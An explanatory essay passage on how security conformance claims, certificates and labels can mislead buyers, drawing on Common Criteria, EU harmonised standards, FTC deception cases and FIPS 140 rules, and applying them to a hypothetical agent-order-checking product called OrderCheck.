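Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, requires a vendor to write down the conditions its product depends on. The vendor's "security target" describes the product, the threats to it and the assumptions about where customers will use it. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. Part 1 of the criteria allows assumptions only about the product's surroundings, because the evaluation is supposed to establish how the product itself behaves.

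For OrderCheck, the vendor could assume that agents have no other way to order. It could not assume that OrderCheck compares the grants correctly.

Buyers can easily miss the assumptions behind a certificate. In 2002, Windows 2000 was certified at a level called EAL4, against requirements meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". Those requirements covered casual or accidental attempts to break in, not determined attackers. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" could connect the system to the open internet and expect far more protection than the evaluation had covered.

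A Common Criteria conformance claim also has to state which edition of the criteria it uses and which set of requirements, or "protection profile", the product follows. Some profiles allow demonstrable conformance, which means a vendor can meet a requirement in a different way if it argues that its solution is equivalent or stricter. This would suit Reece's list, which doesn't specify a mechanism. A vendor that claimed conformance with R1 would have to explain how its format expresses limits and why its comparison catches every wider grant.

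### Presumption of conformity in the EU

In some areas of EU law, authorities presume that a product that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has adopted at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, includes this presumption and requires software sold in the EU to protect against unauthorised access. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the main obligations start on 11 December 2027.

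An Internet-Draft gives no presumption of conformity, and neither would an RFC on its own. If a European body put R1 into a harmonised standard, a product that followed it would be presumed to meet the requirements on access control, but not others, such as those on fixing vulnerabilities. The authorities could still show that the product fell short.

The presumption may not settle a dispute between buyer and seller either. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had bought crushed stone that it blamed for damage to a building in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice held that a presumption based on a harmonised standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was fit for sale under Irish contract law. The case concerned an older law on construction products, but a supplier in a dispute over pumps should not expect a standard to decide who pays.

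### Misleading security claims in the US

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to their decision, even if the company did not mean to mislead anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

The FTC's case against Henry Schein Practice Solutions resembles the situation of an agent-software vendor. The company sold Dentrix G5, software for dental practices, and advertised that it encrypted patient data to industry standards. The FTC alleged that the software used a weaker method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommends, and that the company knew this before the product went on sale. The FTC's final order, issued in 2016, required the company to pay $250,000 and notify affected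 customers, and barred it from misleading customers about its encryption. Because the company settled, the order records the FTC's allegations, not a court's findings.

The customers in that case were dental practices, so a vendor can't assume the rule protects only households. Claiming that OrderCheck "meets R4" when it never checks the sender's key would carry much the same risk. The model statement above would be safer because the vendor could produce a log for every result in it.

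### What if buyers read only the badge?

A busy buyer may look for a logo and skip the carefully worded claim. Badges can also attract untrustworthy sellers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman compared websites carrying the TRUSTe privacy seal with websites that had none, and found that those with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The checks were lax, and a seal is worth most to a seller that customers would otherwise avoid.

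A conformance label has to be true on its own. The law doesn't let a vendor blame the buyer for missing the details. Under the FTC's policy on deception, accurate details in the text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

One way to compare labels is to ask whether a hurried buyer would wrongly believe that the product stops an agent from using Dana's login:

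| Label | Likely effect on a hurried buyer |
|---|---|
| "Agent-safe" | Believes it stops almost anything |
| "Meets 5 of 10 requirements" | Cannot tell which five, and may assume the login is covered |
| "R1, R3, R4, R5, R7 tested. No. 0417" | Learns little without looking up the number |
| "Checks orders sent with a grant. Does not stop agents using your login. No. 0417" | Learns the main limit at once |

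The last label looks best because readers can use its number to find the full statement, and those who never look it up still see the warning. These effects are guesses, but a scheme could test them cheaply by showing each label to 200 buyers and asking whether the product would stop an agent that had Dana's password. If many said yes, the label would need to change, even if its wording was accurate.

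NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* already requires the FIPS 140-3 logo to appear with either "FIPS 140-3 Validated" or "FIPS 140-3 Inside", plus the certificate number. NIST reserves the right to withdraw, at its discretion, a company's permission to use the older FIPS 140-2 logo. "Inside" could still mislead a buyer who doesn't know the rules, and it includes no warning like the one about Dana's login.

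The FIPS label also works because some buyers have to check the validation behind it. US federal agencies that need cryptography must use validated modules, and NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected. NIST tells buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate number and compare it with the register, which lists the exact version and environment. If the two don't match, the vendor is not offering a validated product.

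Few private buyers will have such a duty, but the supplier could give itself one by refusing to pay for OrderCheck until someone had made the comparison. Software could do much of this work if vendors published their statements in a machine-readable form. The supplier's purchasing system could then reject a statement about version 4.1 if the order was for version 4.2, even if nobody there had read the statement.

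### When a claim should lapse

The fact that OrderCheck passed 31 tests in October will always be true. What goes out of date is the suggestion that customers can rely on it now. Several events should end or limit the claim:

| Event | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| An update changes how OrderCheck checks orders | It lapses until someone has tested the new version |
| Reece posts revision 03 | It remains a claim about revision 02 only |
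| The supplier adds a second server | It no longer describes the supplier's installation |
| Someone finds a fault in a requirement the tests covered | The vendor withdraws it at once |
| The end date passes | It lapses, even if nothing seems to have changed |

Rerunning the old tests after an update is not always enough. Bu describes a checking program whose published score did not change when its developer corrected several faults, because none of the tests had reached the faulty code. An unchanged score shows only that the tested parts still work. If OrderCheck's vendor corrects the comparison of very large amounts, the tester has to add a case with a very large amount.

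A conformance scheme for agents should distinguish between revoked and historical certificates, as FIPS 140 does. A revoked certificate is no longer valid, and nobody may use it to show compliance. A historical certificate is usually more than five years old or has not kept up with a change in the rules. Agencies should not put modules with historical certificates in new systems, but may keep using them in older ones after assessing the risk.

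A rule change can affect many products at once. NIST's timetable, which the California health agency HCAI reproduces, set 21 September 2026 as the last day for using FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems. After that day, the modules' certificates were to become historical. A vendor that still advertised one of these modules as suitable for a new federal system would then mislead its customers, even though the module had not changed.

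Six months would be a reasonable initial validity period for a conformance claim, with a longer period once the grant formats settle. Five years, the usual life of a Common Criteria certificate, seems too long for software that checks agents, because the requirements and grant formats are still changing quickly. If claims expired every few weeks, laboratory fees might lead a small vendor to stop testing altogether.

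Outsiders also need a way to challenge a claim before it lapses. When someone sends NIST specific technical evidence against a validated module, the validation programme passes it to the laboratory that tested the module. If a fault is confirmed, the module may come off the active list. NIST also investigates how the laboratory did its testing, because the same gap in the tests could let another vendor's faulty product pass.

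An end date is of little use if nobody enforces it. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every company with its seal annually. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. If OrderCheck's vendor cannot commit to regular retesting, it should publish the October result with its date, without implying that the result is still current.
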